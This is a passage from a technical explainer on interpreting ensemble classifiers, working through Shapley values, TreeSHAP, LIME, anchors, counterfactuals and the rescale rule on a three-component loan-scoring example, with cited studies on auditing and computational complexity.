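A case ends up in exactly one leaf of each tree, and the path to that leaf is the rule that gives the case its coefficient. The explanation is the model's own calculation, so no approximation is needed.

Krishnamoorthy compared the method with other classifiers on twelve datasets, nearly all medical. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The other columns count the conditions a reader would have to check.

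| Method | Mean AUC | Conditions in the whole model | Conditions per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-disjoint trees | 0.830 | 72 | 30 |
| RuleFit (weighted rules that may overlap) | 0.831 | 78 | 78 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.838 | 1,773 | 279 |
| Explainable boosting machine (a curve per feature, plus some pairs) | 0.853 | 13,597 | 29 |

The source-disjoint trees are a good choice for an auditor who wants to read the entire model. They are less useful to an officer reviewing one decision, because the explainable boosting machine was more accurate and needed about as many conditions per prediction. RuleFit had nearly the same accuracy and total length, but its rules can contradict each other. In one dataset, two rules covered almost the same cases, but one lowered the score by 1.23 and the other raised it by 0.17.

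The terms are also less separate than the name suggests, because the standard version allows features outside the trees to reuse information from the trees or from one another. A strict version forbids this and has a lower mean AUC, 0.813.

Even an exact explanation is only one of several possible ones. When Krishnamoorthy removed one feature from a breast cancer dataset and retrained the model on the same patients, a rule that had used variation in the radius of cell nuclei used variation in their area instead. The new rule picked out the same patients and had almost the same coefficient. A report on each model would be accurate, but the two would give a doctor different reasons for the same verdict. Krishnamoorthy did not test the models on reviewers and acknowledges that counting conditions does not measure how hard they are to understand.

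### Engines for opaque components

A bank can keep an accurate component that people can't interpret and add a separate engine to explain its verdicts. Some engines need access to the component's internal structure, while others only send it altered cases and record the scores it returns.

| Engine | Input | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | the trees, the case, baseline cases | a signed amount per feature | one pass through every tree per baseline case |
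| LIME | the case, a way to alter it, the component's scores | coefficients of a simple local model | thousands of scores per explanation |
| Anchors | the case, a population to sample from, the component's verdicts | a rule with its precision and coverage | many verdicts for each candidate rule |
| Counterfactual search | the case, a measure of distance, permitted changes | an altered case with the opposite verdict | a search that may be long |
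| Similar past cases | stored cases with known outcomes, a measure of distance | the nearest cases and their outcomes | storage and one comparison per stored case |

A small version of component A makes it possible to compare them. Suppose A is a decision tree that uses only two features, the share of income that goes on existing debts and the length of the credit history. The applicant spends 45% of their income on debts and has a two-year credit history. The tree splits at 35% and at five years:

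| | History of five years or more | History under five years |
|---|---|---|
| Debts up to 35% of income | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Debts above 35% of income | 0.36 | 0.62 |

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For a classifier, the players are the features and the winnings are the change in the score. To measure the contribution of a feature, the engine compares the applicant with a baseline, for example an applicant who spends 25% of their income on debts and has an eight-year history. It starts with the baseline's features and replaces them with the applicant's one at a time. A feature's contribution can depend on the order of replacement, so the Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. With m features,

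φᵢ = (1 / m!) × sum over all m! orders of [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S is the set of features replaced before feature i, and v(S) is the component's score for the resulting mixture of applicant and baseline.

Two features can be added in two orders. If the debts come first, they raise the score from 0.20 to 0.36, and the history then raises it to 0.62. If the history comes first, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30, and the debts then raise it to 0.62.

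φ(debts) = (0.16 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.24

φ(history) = (0.26 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

The two attributions add up to 0.42, the difference between the applicant's 0.62 and the baseline's 0.20. Shapley values always add up this way, which makes them convenient for a report because they account for the whole difference.

Shapley values don't predict how the score would change if a feature changed. A longer history would lower the score to 0.36, not to the 0.44 an officer might expect from the +0.18 reported for history. The drop is larger because a short history and high debts together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Shapley values split this joint effect between the two features, so the report doesn't show that it exists.

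The mixtures can also describe people who could hardly exist, such as a twenty-year-old with a thirty-year credit history, and a component's score for them may mean little. One alternative is to average the scores of real people who share the features already replaced. But if people with short credit histories also tend to have high debts, this can attribute part of a component's score to the length of the history even when the component doesn't use it.

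An exact calculation needs a score for every possible mixture. With a single baseline case, that means four scores for two features and more than a million for twenty. Engines that work with any kind of model therefore score only a sample of mixtures. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) point out in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that the resulting attributions vary with the sample and that the calculation can still be too slow for large systems.

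### How TreeSHAP works

TreeSHAP avoids this sampling for decision trees. At each split, it checks whether the applicant and the baseline go the same way. If they do, it follows that branch. If they part, it follows both and notes which of the two the feature has to come from to reach each branch. (If the same feature already decided a split higher up, the earlier choice stands.)

When the engine reaches a leaf, it knows that a features must come from the applicant and b from the baseline. Each of the a features gains the leaf's value times (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!, and each of the b features loses the value times a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!. These fractions are the shares of all orders in which that feature makes the leaf reachable or puts it out of reach. In component A, both fractions are always ½, so

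φ(debts) = ½ × (0.62 + 0.36 − 0.30 − 0.20) = 0.24

φ(history) = ½ × (0.62 + 0.30 − 0.36 − 0.20) = 0.18

These are the same values as before, and the engine passed through the tree only once. For an ensemble, the engine adds up the results from each tree. Another version of TreeSHAP weights each branch by the number of training cases that went down it, instead of using separate baseline cases.

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly, so mistakes usually come from misreading its output. Boosted trees normally add up log-odds, and many tools report attributions on that scale. If a component's score is 0.5, an attribution of +0.4 in log-odds corresponds to about ten percentage points, but a reader could easily mistake it for forty.

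It also works only for trees. For neural networks, Chen and colleagues offer DeepSHAP, which calculates attributions backwards through the network layer by layer. In their tests it was at least ten times faster than engines that only query the model, but it is an approximation and can lack some of the mathematical guarantees of exact Shapley values. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest it may be better to run a slower method to completion or use a readable model.

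### What the baseline changes

The baseline determines what question the attributions answer. If the officer asks why this applicant is riskier than a settled borrower with low debts, both features matter. If she asks why the applicant is riskier than other people with short histories, the history drops out because it is the same on both sides:

| Baseline for component A | Baseline score | Debts | History |
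|---|---|---|---|
| Low debts, long history | 0.20 | +0.24 | +0.18 |
| Low debts, short history | 0.30 | +0.32 | 0 |
| High debts, long history | 0.36 | 0 | +0.26 |

All three rows are correct, and all are for the same applicant and component. If a report prints attributions without the baseline, the officer has to guess what the applicant is being compared with.

Chen and colleagues show the same effect in a model that predicts whether people will die within fifteen years. When a 74-year-old man was compared with the general population, his age and sex accounted for most of his predicted risk. When he was compared with other older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. They recommend averaging the attributions over many baseline cases rather than using one. To choose the baselines, they group people by features that matter but can't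 be changed, such as age and sex, and compare each person with their own group.

A baseline of people the same age works well for a doctor advising a patient on what to change, but it can hide age discrimination in lending. If a bank compares every applicant with people of the same age, age will have an attribution close to zero in every report, even if the component penalises young applicants heavily. An auditor looking for age discrimination needs a baseline that includes other age groups.

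A baseline is also different from the decision threshold. Component B gave the applicant a score of 0.48, so it would accept the loan. If B's baseline score is 0.20, its attributions add up to +0.28, and the largest will probably look like reasons to reject because they explain why the applicant is riskier than the baseline. To explain why a score fell on one side of the threshold, a bank could use a baseline of applicants who only just qualified.

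### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, can explain any component that returns scores. It generates altered copies of the application, usually several thousand, and has the component score them. It then gives the copies that are most similar to the application the greatest weight and fits a simple model, normally a weighted sum of a few features, to the component's scores. If f(z) is the component's score for copy z, g(z) the simple model's score and π(z) the weight, LIME looks for the g that minimises

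sum over all copies z of π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )²

The coefficients of g are the explanation. Unlike Shapley values, they don't have to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, so an engineer can't directly average the two kinds of attribution when combining components.

The result depends on how widely the copies vary and how quickly the weights fall off. If all the copies of the application have debts between 40% and 50% and histories under four years, component A scores every copy 0.62, and LIME would give both features a coefficient of zero, as if neither mattered. With a wider range, some copies would cross the splits in the tree, and both features would get nonzero coefficients. There is no single correct width, and because the copies are random, two runs with the same settings can differ.

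Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, measured how far LIME and SHAP agree when they explain the same component. They applied both methods to a boosted tree model that classified 11,392 logic gates using five features. The average rank correlation between their attributions was 0.30. This does not prove either method wrong, because they measure different things. But a reviewer who reads only the top reason could often get a different one from LIME than from SHAP, even with only five features.

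Whitten and colleagues argue that neither engine gives engineers what they need, because a number for a feature doesn't show what is suspicious about the circuit. They prefer explanations based on named circuit properties. Their argument seems plausible, although they designed the property-based method they recommend.

### Rules and counterfactuals

An anchor is a rule whose conditions are enough, or nearly enough, to determine the component's verdict. For component A, it could be "debts above 35% of income and a credit history under five years". Every applicant who meets these conditions gets the same verdict, so the rule's precision is 100%. If 6% of applicants meet them, its coverage is 6%. To find an anchor, the engine typically starts with no conditions, adds them one at a time, and tests each candidate rule on sampled applicants until one reaches the required precision, often 95%.

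That tolerance can leave out an important condition. If 96% of applicants with high debts also have short histories, "debts above 35%" passes the test alone. The officer would then not learn that A would have accepted the same applicant with a longer history. Near the boundary between verdicts, an anchor may instead need so many conditions that it applies to hardly anyone else. A precision of 95% means that the component gives 95% of such applicants the same verdict, which could be wrong for all of them.

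A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that reverses the verdict. Component A would accept the applicant if their debts fell from 45% to 35% of income, or if they had three more years of credit history. Which change is smaller depends on how the engineers compare percentage points with years. They may also exclude changes that the applicant can't make or that are unlikely in combination. The search can check every leaf of a small tree. For a neural network, it can usually find a change that works but may be unable to prove that no smaller one exists.

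A counterfactual for one component of an ensemble doesn't always show an applicant how to get the loan. B and C both accept the application, so a search on either returns a change that would make it reject, such as additional debt. The officer could use this to judge how secure that component's verdict is, but it doesn't help the applicant. Even a counterfactual for A doesn't guarantee an acceptance, because the same change could affect the scores of B and C.

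### Similar past cases

An engine can also support its verdict by citing similar training cases. Whitten and colleagues' 2024 work on malicious circuits stored each training case with its origin, so that an engineer could look up similar circuits in their original designs. For each new case, the engine finds the nearest training cases and calculates how strongly they support each verdict. A training case at distance d has a weight of 1 / (d + 1)², multiplied by about 263 if it is malicious, because malicious cases were that much rarer.

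The nearest cases supported the classifier's verdict 97.4% of the time. High agreement is unsurprising, because more than 99% of the training cases were harmless, and two procedures that label nearly everything harmless will nearly always agree.

The classifier correctly identified one malicious circuit with 98.1% support from the circuit's neighbours, although 238 of the 253 neighbours were harmless. Without the extra weight for malicious cases, the support would have been about 16%. All eleven training cases with features identical to the circuit's were malicious, which is much better evidence than the percentage. A reviewer should therefore see the cases and their counts.

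In another example, the classifier missed a malicious circuit. The training data contained 57 cases with identical features, all harmless. Precedents could not have exposed the mistake, because the features did not distinguish this circuit from the harmless ones.

The engine compares stored cases without looking at how the component reached its score, so similar cases can explain the component's reasoning poorly. They may still be more useful to an officer than a faithful attribution, because they include what happened to earlier borrowers. But a bank will have few such cases for the kinds of applicants it has always turned away.

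### How much explanations tell an auditor

*XAudit* measures how informative an explanation is by comparing how many cases an auditor must submit, with and without it, to learn whether a particular feature, such as gender, can ever change a verdict. The auditor cannot see the classifier but receives a verdict and an explanation for each case.

Without explanations, she can submit pairs of applications that differ only in gender. If at least 1% of these pairs would get different verdicts, she needs about 300 random pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one. With counterfactuals, a single application is enough to tell whether a linear classifier uses gender, because the smallest change that reverses its verdict alters each feature in proportion to its weight. The change therefore includes gender if and only if the classifier uses it.

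This works only if the engine can change every feature. A bank that gives applicants realistic advice will have configured its engine never to change gender, so its counterfactuals would leave gender out whether or not the classifier uses it. The auditor would need an unrestricted version of the engine.

An anchor may give the auditor no new information. Suppose a classifier rejects everyone below a certain income, and an applicant with 30,000 euros receives the rule "incomes between 10,000 and 30,000 are rejected". An auditor who knows that a lower income never helps could have inferred this rule from the verdict. *XAudit* proves that, in the worst case, an auditor of a linear classifier needs as many cases with anchors as with verdicts alone. Typical anchors were more useful in its experiments. On a dataset of personal incomes, the auditor needed fewer than half as many cases to estimate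 the classifier's weights equally well.

For decision trees, the natural explanation is the path the case took through the tree. In the worst case, the number of cases an auditor needs to check a tree grows in proportion to its size, but the averages were much lower. For a tree of 234 nodes trained on credit card defaults, the auditor needed an average of 17 cases to find out whether the tree used the customer's sex, compared with 176 for random testing. For a tree of 1,030 nodes, the averages were 54 and 905.

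All these results assume that the provider gives truthful explanations, and checking them can take more testing than they save. The bound in *XAudit* requires about 740 sampled cases to estimate one anchor's precision to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Random testing would need only about 60 pairs to detect a feature that changes the verdict in 5% of pairs. *XAudit* therefore recommends testing without explanations if the provider is likely to lie about them.

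The proofs cover linear classifiers and single decision trees, so they don't apply to most ensembles as a whole. An auditor with access to the components could still test the simple ones separately. If a feature affects none of the component scores and the aggregation rule does not use it directly, it cannot affect the combined score. If it does affect a component, she has to find out whether that effect can ever change the bank's decision.

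## Combining the component explanations

The loan officer reviews one decision, so the bank has to turn three explanations into one. This is simple if the explanations are Shapley values and the system takes a weighted average of the scores. It is harder for votes, verdicts and most meta-learners.

The two-question tree was a simplified stand-in for component A. In the full loan case, all three components use the applicant's existing debts, late payments and income. The baseline is an applicant whom each component scores at 0.22.

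| Component | Debts | Late payments | Income | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25 | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.40 | 0.62 |
| B | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.26 | 0.48 |
| C | −0.05 | +0.18 | −0.05 | +0.08 | 0.30 |

The debts are the main reason for classifier A's decision, but in C they count slightly in the applicant's favour. The income counts against the applicant in B and slightly in their favour in A and C.

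### Why attributions can be averaged

Shapley values are averages of score changes, so it is enough to look at a single change. For any mixture S of the baseline's features and the applicant's, the combined score is the weighted average of the component scores:

v(S) = 0.5 v_A(S) + 0.3 v_B(S) + 0.2 v_C(S)

If replacing feature i changes the three component scores by certain amounts, it therefore changes the combined score by the weighted average of those amounts. This is true at every step of every order of replacement, so it is also true of the average over all orders:

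φᵢ(ensemble) = 0.5 φᵢ(A) + 0.3 φᵢ(B) + 0.2 φᵢ(C)

For the debts, this gives 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.145. The method works however complicated the components are, as long as the last step is a weighted sum. Chen and colleagues point out that this covers bagged ensembles, which weight each of k models by 1/k; boosted ensembles, which add the models' outputs; and stacking with a linear meta-learner. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) uses the same property to explain a forest one tree at a time.

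The component explanations must use the same set of features. If a component ignores a feature, its attribution for that feature is zero, which causes no problem. But if component A uses debts as a share of income and component B uses debts and income in euros, "debts" means something different in each. The engines then have to trace both components' attributions back to the fields on the application form before averaging them.

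The component explanations must also use the same person or group as their baseline. Suppose B's engine used a different baseline applicant, whom B scores at 0.35. B's attributions would add up to 0.13, and the merged ones to 0.255. The report would then be comparing the applicant with a blend of two people, though nothing would look wrong. The components don't have to give the shared baseline the same score, although they happen to here.

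Finally, the attributions must be on the scale that the system averages. In log-odds, A's attributions would add up to about 1.76 instead of 0.40 and would far outweigh the others. Converting them afterwards can also change the order of the most important features, as happened when Chen and colleagues rescaled one model's log-odds attributions to probabilities.

### Reasons that cancel out

Multiplying each component's attributions by its weight gives the full account of the combined score:

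| Component | Debts | Late payments | Income | Component's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weight 0.5) | +0.125 | +0.100 | −0.025 | 0.200 |
| B (weight 0.3) | +0.030 | +0.018 | +0.030 | 0.078 |
| C (weight 0.2) | −0.010 | +0.036 | −0.010 | 0.016 |
| Ensemble | +0.145 | +0.154 | −0.005 | 0.294 |

The total of 0.294 is the difference between the combined score of 0.514 and the baseline score of 0.22. Late payments are the main reason overall, although debts are the main reason in A, the most heavily weighted component. Late payments count against the applicant in all three components, whereas C's contribution for debts partly offsets those of the other two.

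Income has a merged attribution of −0.005, so a report that lists only the largest reasons would leave it out. But every component uses income. It seems irrelevant only because B's attribution of +0.030 nearly cancels the combined −0.035 from A and C.

That disagreement could decide the case. B's contribution from income is more than twice the margin of 0.014. If income had contributed nothing to B's score and B's other attributions had stayed the same, its score would have been 0.38 and the combined score 0.484, an acceptance. The officer can't tell from the table whether B is right about the income, but she has a good reason to look at the payslips, which she probably wouldn't do if she saw only the bottom row.

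A bank can detect automatically when contributions cancel out by adding up their absolute values. Income then comes to 0.065, thirteen times its merged value. Debts come to 0.165, compared with 0.145 when merged, and late payments come to 0.154 either way. Where the two figures are far apart, the report should include the breakdown by component.

Attributions can also cancel out before they reach this table. If B is a forest of 500 trees, its +0.10 for income is an average, and income may have counted in the applicant's favour in some of the trees. The same can happen when an engine averages over many baseline cases, because an income above half of them and below the other half may get an attribution near zero. A breakdown by tree would be too long to read, so it is reasonable to stop at the named components.

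In the right-hand column, classifier A accounts for 0.200 of the 0.294, or 68%. Classifier C's share is also positive, even though C would have accepted the loan, because the shares measure distance from the baseline, not the threshold. Relative to the threshold, only A favoured rejection.

### Votes and thresholds

Averaging fails when the system turns scores into verdicts, because a verdict doesn't change in proportion to the score. If the features have no joint effects within any component, the score of any mixture is 0.22 plus the attributions of the features taken from the applicant.

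Under a majority vote, A votes to reject only if both the debts and the late payments come from the applicant. With only one of them, its score is at most 0.47. The Shapley values of A's vote are ½ for debts, ½ for late payments and 0 for income. B's and C's scores stay below 0.5 for every mixture, so their votes have attributions of zero. Averaged over the three classifiers, the attributions are 1/6, 1/6 and 0, which correctly explain the rise in the share of votes for rejection from zero to a third. But they don't explain the majority verdict, which is acceptance for the baseline, the applicant and every mixture of the two, so its attributions are all zero.

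A threshold on the weighted average causes a similar problem:

| What the attributions explain | Debts | Late payments | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | +0.145 | +0.154 | −0.005 | 0.294 |
| Rejection at a threshold of 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejection at a threshold of 0.37 | 1/3 | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1 |
| Majority verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The applicant and the components are the same in both rows, but the attributions of the verdict are roughly proportional to those of the score at the bank's threshold of 0.5 and not at 0.37. The late payments alone would take the combined score to 0.374, a rejection at the lower threshold, but adding the applicant's income brings it down to 0.369, an acceptance. Income has only a tiny effect on the score, but it now changes the verdict in one of the six orders of replacement, so its attribution for the verdict is −1/6.

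A bank that averages component attributions should present the averages as reasons for the score. It can separately state how the score compared with the threshold.

### Stacking

Logistic regression is a partial exception among meta-learners because its log-odds, though not its output probability, are a weighted sum of the component scores. Engineers can therefore combine the component attributions using the meta-learner's coefficients as weights, as long as they report the result in log-odds.

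A meta-learner made of trees or a neural network has no fixed weights for averaging the component explanations. Chen and colleagues used data from a large American health survey to train five neural networks to predict death, then combined the networks in three ways. A plain average did better than any single network, logistic regression did better than the average, and boosted trees did best. Logistic regression relied mainly on the two most accurate networks. In the boosted trees, high risk scores from one of those two networks lowered the final prediction. A feature that raised this network's score could therefore lower the final prediction, and averaging the explanations with positive weights would give its contribution the wrong sign.

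### The generalized rescale rule

Chen and colleagues offer a rule for such chains of models. It starts by treating the component scores as the meta-learner's features and calculating an attribution for each of them. Let ψ_k be the attribution of component k's score, and d_k the difference between that component's scores for the applicant and the baseline. The ratio ψ_k / d_k is then the amount by which the final score moved for each unit of the component's score. The rule multiplies the component's own attributions by this ratio and adds up the results:

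φᵢ = φᵢ(1) × ψ₁/d₁ + φᵢ(2) × ψ₂/d₂ + … + φᵢ(M) × ψ_M/d_M

If d_k is zero, the rule sets the ratio to zero. In a longer chain, the engine repeats the calculation at each link, working back from the final output. With several baseline cases, it runs the whole procedure for each one and averages the results.

For the bank's weighted average, the attributions of the three component scores are 0.200, 0.078 and 0.016. Dividing them by 0.40, 0.26 and 0.08 gives back the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the merged values are the same as before.

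Now suppose the bank uses boosted trees as its meta-learner, and their attributions are +0.300 for A's score, −0.052 for B's and +0.040 for C's. The ratios are 0.75, −0.2 and 0.5. The rule gives

debts: 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.05) = 0.1425

late payments: 0.75 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.228

income: 0.75 × (−0.05) − 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.05) = −0.0825

B still treats the income as a risk, but this meta-learner lowers the final score when B's score is high. The contributions from income no longer cancel out, so the income becomes a clear reason in the applicant's favour.

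The three results add up to 0.288, as do the attributions of the component scores. This property is called efficiency, and Chen and colleagues prove that the rule preserves it at every link. Each component's attributions add up to d_k, so multiplying them by ψ_k / d_k makes them add up to ψ_k.

A correct total doesn't guarantee that the individual attributions are correct. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) derives an earlier form of the rule and describes it as clearly an approximation when the chain contains nonlinear steps. The rule assumes that each unit of a component's score has the same effect on the final output, which isn't true of a meta-learner that reacts only when A's score passes 0.6. In a toy test, the paper compares the rule with exact Shapley values for a function that adds 100 to the sum of four inputs and replaces negative results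 with zero. An alternative that treated inputs raising the total separately from those lowering it came much closer to the exact values.

### When a component's score is close to its baseline

Dividing by d_k causes trouble when d_k is small. Suppose component C had given income an attribution of −0.12 instead of −0.05. Its score would then be 0.23, only 0.01 above the baseline. Suppose also that the meta-learner is a tree with a split at 0.225, which makes C's score worth +0.06. The ratio is 0.06 / 0.01 = 6, and C's attributions become

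debts −0.30, late payments +1.08, income −0.72

The late payments appear to have raised a probability by 108 percentage points, which is impossible. The three figures still add up to 0.06, so checking the total would not reveal the error. This error couldn't occur with a weighted average, because C's share would shrink in proportion to d_k. It requires a meta-learner that responds sharply to a small change, as trees do at a split.

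If C's score equals its baseline score exactly, the rule drops all of C's reasons, even strong ones. For example, if income's attribution is −0.13, C's attributions add up to zero and the rule sets the ratio to zero. Yet under the bank's weighted average, C's late payments still contribute +0.036, its debts −0.010 and its income −0.026. Chen and colleagues state that the rule is exact for chains of linear models, but their proof cancels out the division, so this case is an exception.

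Averaging over many baseline cases makes an exact zero less harmful, since a component will rarely match all of them. But it also makes a very small d_k more likely, and one extreme ratio can distort an average of 100 ratios. Engineers should therefore log the ratios and check any unusually large ones. They could also adapt the alternative from the toy test and pass back a component's raising and lowering reasons in two separate groups, so that they don't offset each other before the division.

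### A loan decision shared by three companies

A lender often buys scores from other companies, which won't let it see the models that produced them. The lender can then report that the applicant's credit score was low, but not why it was low. Chen and colleagues designed their rule partly for this situation.

The simulation used a public dataset of applications for home equity credit lines, where the task is to predict whether a homeowner will repay within two years. A "fraud" model made of boosted trees used three features about when the applicant had opened credit accounts. A "credit" model, a neural network, used nine features, mostly about past payments. The bank's own model, also made of boosted trees, used the scores from these two models and the remaining ten features.

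The explanation passes between the companies in four steps:

1. All three agree on the same baseline applicants.
2. The bank explains its own model and sends each company the attribution of that company's score.
3. Each company uses the rescale rule to divide this attribution among its own features.
4. The companies return the results, and the bank adds them to the attributions of its own features.

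No one hands over a model during the procedure. When the researchers explained the bank's model alone, the two scores the bank had bought were among the most important features. The full procedure traced these scores back to facts an applicant would recognise. The fraud score relied heavily on the age of the oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment.

To test the attributions, the researchers used 1,000 applicants and 100 baseline cases, and replaced the five features that had the largest attributions in each direction. Better attributions should change the prediction more. The rule performed about as well as the best engines that query the whole system, and was several orders of magnitude faster. LIME was about ten times slower than the rule and considerably less accurate.

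The simulation was easier than a real market would be because one research team held all the data, so every baseline applicant had a complete record with all three "companies". The fraud model was trained to predict repayment rather than fraud. The system as a whole was also weak, with an AUC of 0.681. The researchers trained the bank's model on scores that the other two models had given to their own training cases, which may have led it to give those scores too much weight.

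A real bank would also have to trust the attributions that companies return. It could check that they add up to the amount it sent, but a company could move part of an embarrassing attribution from one feature to another without changing the total.

Chen and colleagues advise preferring exact methods or readable models for high-stakes decisions, and their own example, lending, is one. They consider the rule better suited to finding faults in models and suggesting questions for further study. The rule doesn't guarantee that two systems with identical outputs get identical attributions, because the result can depend on how engineers divide the calculation into steps. Chen and colleagues defend the lending example by arguing that neither exact methods nor readable models are feasible when the component models belong to different companies, but this defence doesn't apply to a bank that owns all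 its components.

### Explaining the whole system as one function

Such a bank can treat the whole system, from application to combined score, as a single function and explain it with an engine that needs only inputs and outputs. Pratama and Tseng explained their stacked loan system this way. The method works with any aggregation rule and can explain the decision as easily as the score.

Running the sampling engine on the whole system takes more computing time, because every mixture it samples has to pass through all the components. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) tested two sampling engines on a neural network that fed a boosted tree model, with 60 simulated features. They used 2,000 samples per explanation for one engine and 4,000 for the other, the numbers at which the tenth-largest attribution had stabilized. That much computation is practical for one rejected loan, but perhaps not for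 every card payment.

Sampling also makes small attributions unreliable. If the sampling error is around 0.01, income's attribution of −0.005 could come out positive in one run and negative in the next.

The more serious drawback for an officer is that the result doesn't show the components separately. Even a perfect calculation would return only +0.145, +0.154 and −0.005, which don't reveal that the components disagree about income. Seeing that disagreement requires explaining each component separately, as well as the meta-learner if there is one.

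If a bank combines its classifiers with a weighted average, it can explain the whole system directly, combine the component explanations separately, and compare the results. They should be identical apart from sampling error. If they aren't, somebody has probably mixed up two baselines or two scales. With a nonlinear meta-learner, the difference shows how far off the rescale rule is for that applicant. It seems sensible to take the merged attributions from the whole system and use the component explanations to break them down by classifier.

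### One counterfactual for several decisions

Counterfactuals can't be averaged. If one component would reverse its verdict for lower debts and another for fewer late payments, making half of each change may reverse neither verdict. A change can also help the applicant with one component and hurt with another. For example, if the applicant's debts fell to the baseline's level and the features had no joint effects, A's score would fall to 0.37 and B's to 0.38, but C's would rise to 0.35.

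Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2022), in *One Explanation to Rule them All*, search instead for a single change that works for several decisions at once. Let x be the original case, x′ the altered one, and hᵢ(x′) the output of classifier i, positive for one verdict and negative for the other. The wanted verdict yᵢ is +1 or −1. The method looks for the x′ that minimises

distance(x′, x) + λ(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_M)

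subject to yᵢhᵢ(x′) ≥ −ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every classifier

Without the ξ terms, x′ would have to satisfy every classifier, which may be impossible. Each ξᵢ measures how far x′ falls short of satisfying classifier i, and λ sets the penalty for falling short. A high λ allows a large change to the case in order to satisfy every classifier, while a low λ favors a smaller change that leaves the hardest classifiers unsatisfied.

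The experiment used a simulated water network with 29 pressure sensors and two flow meters. For each pressure sensor, a linear model predicted the reading from the other 30 instruments, and a large enough error set off an alarm. A faulty sensor therefore affects many predictions besides its own. Artelt and colleagues simulated 434 periods of three months, each with one faulty sensor, and looked for the smallest change to the readings that would have prevented the alarms. They suspected the sensor whose reading had to change most.

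The joint counterfactual identified the faulty sensor in 97% of cases. For comparison, the researchers calculated a separate counterfactual for each model and chose the sensor that most of them pointed to. This method never identified the faulty sensor. Each separate counterfactual turned off the alarm with a very small change that relied on a peculiarity of its own model, and most of them pointed to the same wrong sensor.

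The task suited the joint method unusually well because there was exactly one fault, it was in an input that the models shared, and all the models were linear. Artelt and colleagues leave cases with several faults, nonlinear models and formal guarantees for later work. A loan application normally has no single faulty input to find. But if a clerk has typed a monthly income into the annual income field, the application has exactly one faulty input, and all three components receive it. A joint counterfactual that changes mainly the income might then help an officer find the error, although nobody has tested this on loans.

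The joint method can require larger changes than an applicant needs to make. B and C already accept the loan, so getting all three components to accept it means lowering A's score from 0.62 to below 0.5. If B's and C's scores stayed the same, the combined score would fall to about 0.454, although any score below 0.5 is enough. If the applicant wants to know the least they have to change, the bank should search on the combined score. An advantage of the stricter counterfactual is that an application all three components accept would still be accepted if the bank changed its weights.

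### Which ensembles can be explained efficiently

Some explanations take so long to compute exactly that no bank could use them. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied when this happens for ensembles that decide by vote or by a threshold on a weighted sum. They considered five tasks:

- checking whether a given set of features is sufficient, meaning that it fixes the verdict whatever the other features are
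- finding the smallest sufficient set
- finding the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the verdict
- counting how often the verdict survives when only some features are fixed
- calculating Shapley values of the verdict

In the table, "fast" means the time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. "Slow" means no method can guarantee this, under standard assumptions in computer science.

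| Components | One model | Fixed number of models | Fixed size, any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | fast, except for the smallest sufficient set | fast, except for the smallest sufficient set | slow |
| Linear classifiers | fast, except for counting and Shapley values | slow from two models | slow |
| Neural networks | slow | slow | slow |

Making the components smaller doesn't help if there can be any number of them. Using fewer components helps, but only if they are trees. A case ends up in one leaf of each tree, so an engine can list every combination of leaves and check which verdict it produces. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ combinations. Three trees of 1,000 leaves have up to a billion, which a computer can handle. A hundred trees of eight leaves have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to list. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend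 a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

Linear classifiers, unlike decision trees, have no leaves to list, and combining them can be hard even when each one is easy to explain. Suppose one classifier votes to accept when a sum of features is below 1,000, and another when it is above 1,000. If one vote is enough for acceptance, the system rejects only when the sum is exactly 1,000. Finding out whether a rejection is possible then means checking whether the features can add up to exactly that total, which is a classic hard problem.

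*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) reaches matching conclusions for trees that decide by majority vote. It also considers the more modest goal of finding a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped, even if a different set is smaller. Such a set is fast to find when the number of trees is fixed. An officer loses little by accepting it, because a reason with four conditions isn't much worse than one with three.

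These results describe the worst case. Software for solving logical constraints can often compute explanations for tree ensembles of practical size, and sampling gives approximate answers where exact ones are infeasible. "Interpretable" in this work means only that a computer can produce the explanation quickly, so a tree with 1,000 leaves qualifies even though it would be tedious for a person to read.

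The complexity of computing Shapley values depends on whether the bank explains the verdict or the score. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) therefore distinguishes between tree ensembles that output a class and those that output a number. When the output is the average of the trees' scores, the engine can still process one tree at a time. According to *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021), the time for T trees with L leaves and depth D grows roughly as T × L × D², so doubling the number of trees roughly doubles the time. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of five, the formula gives on the order of 800,000 steps.

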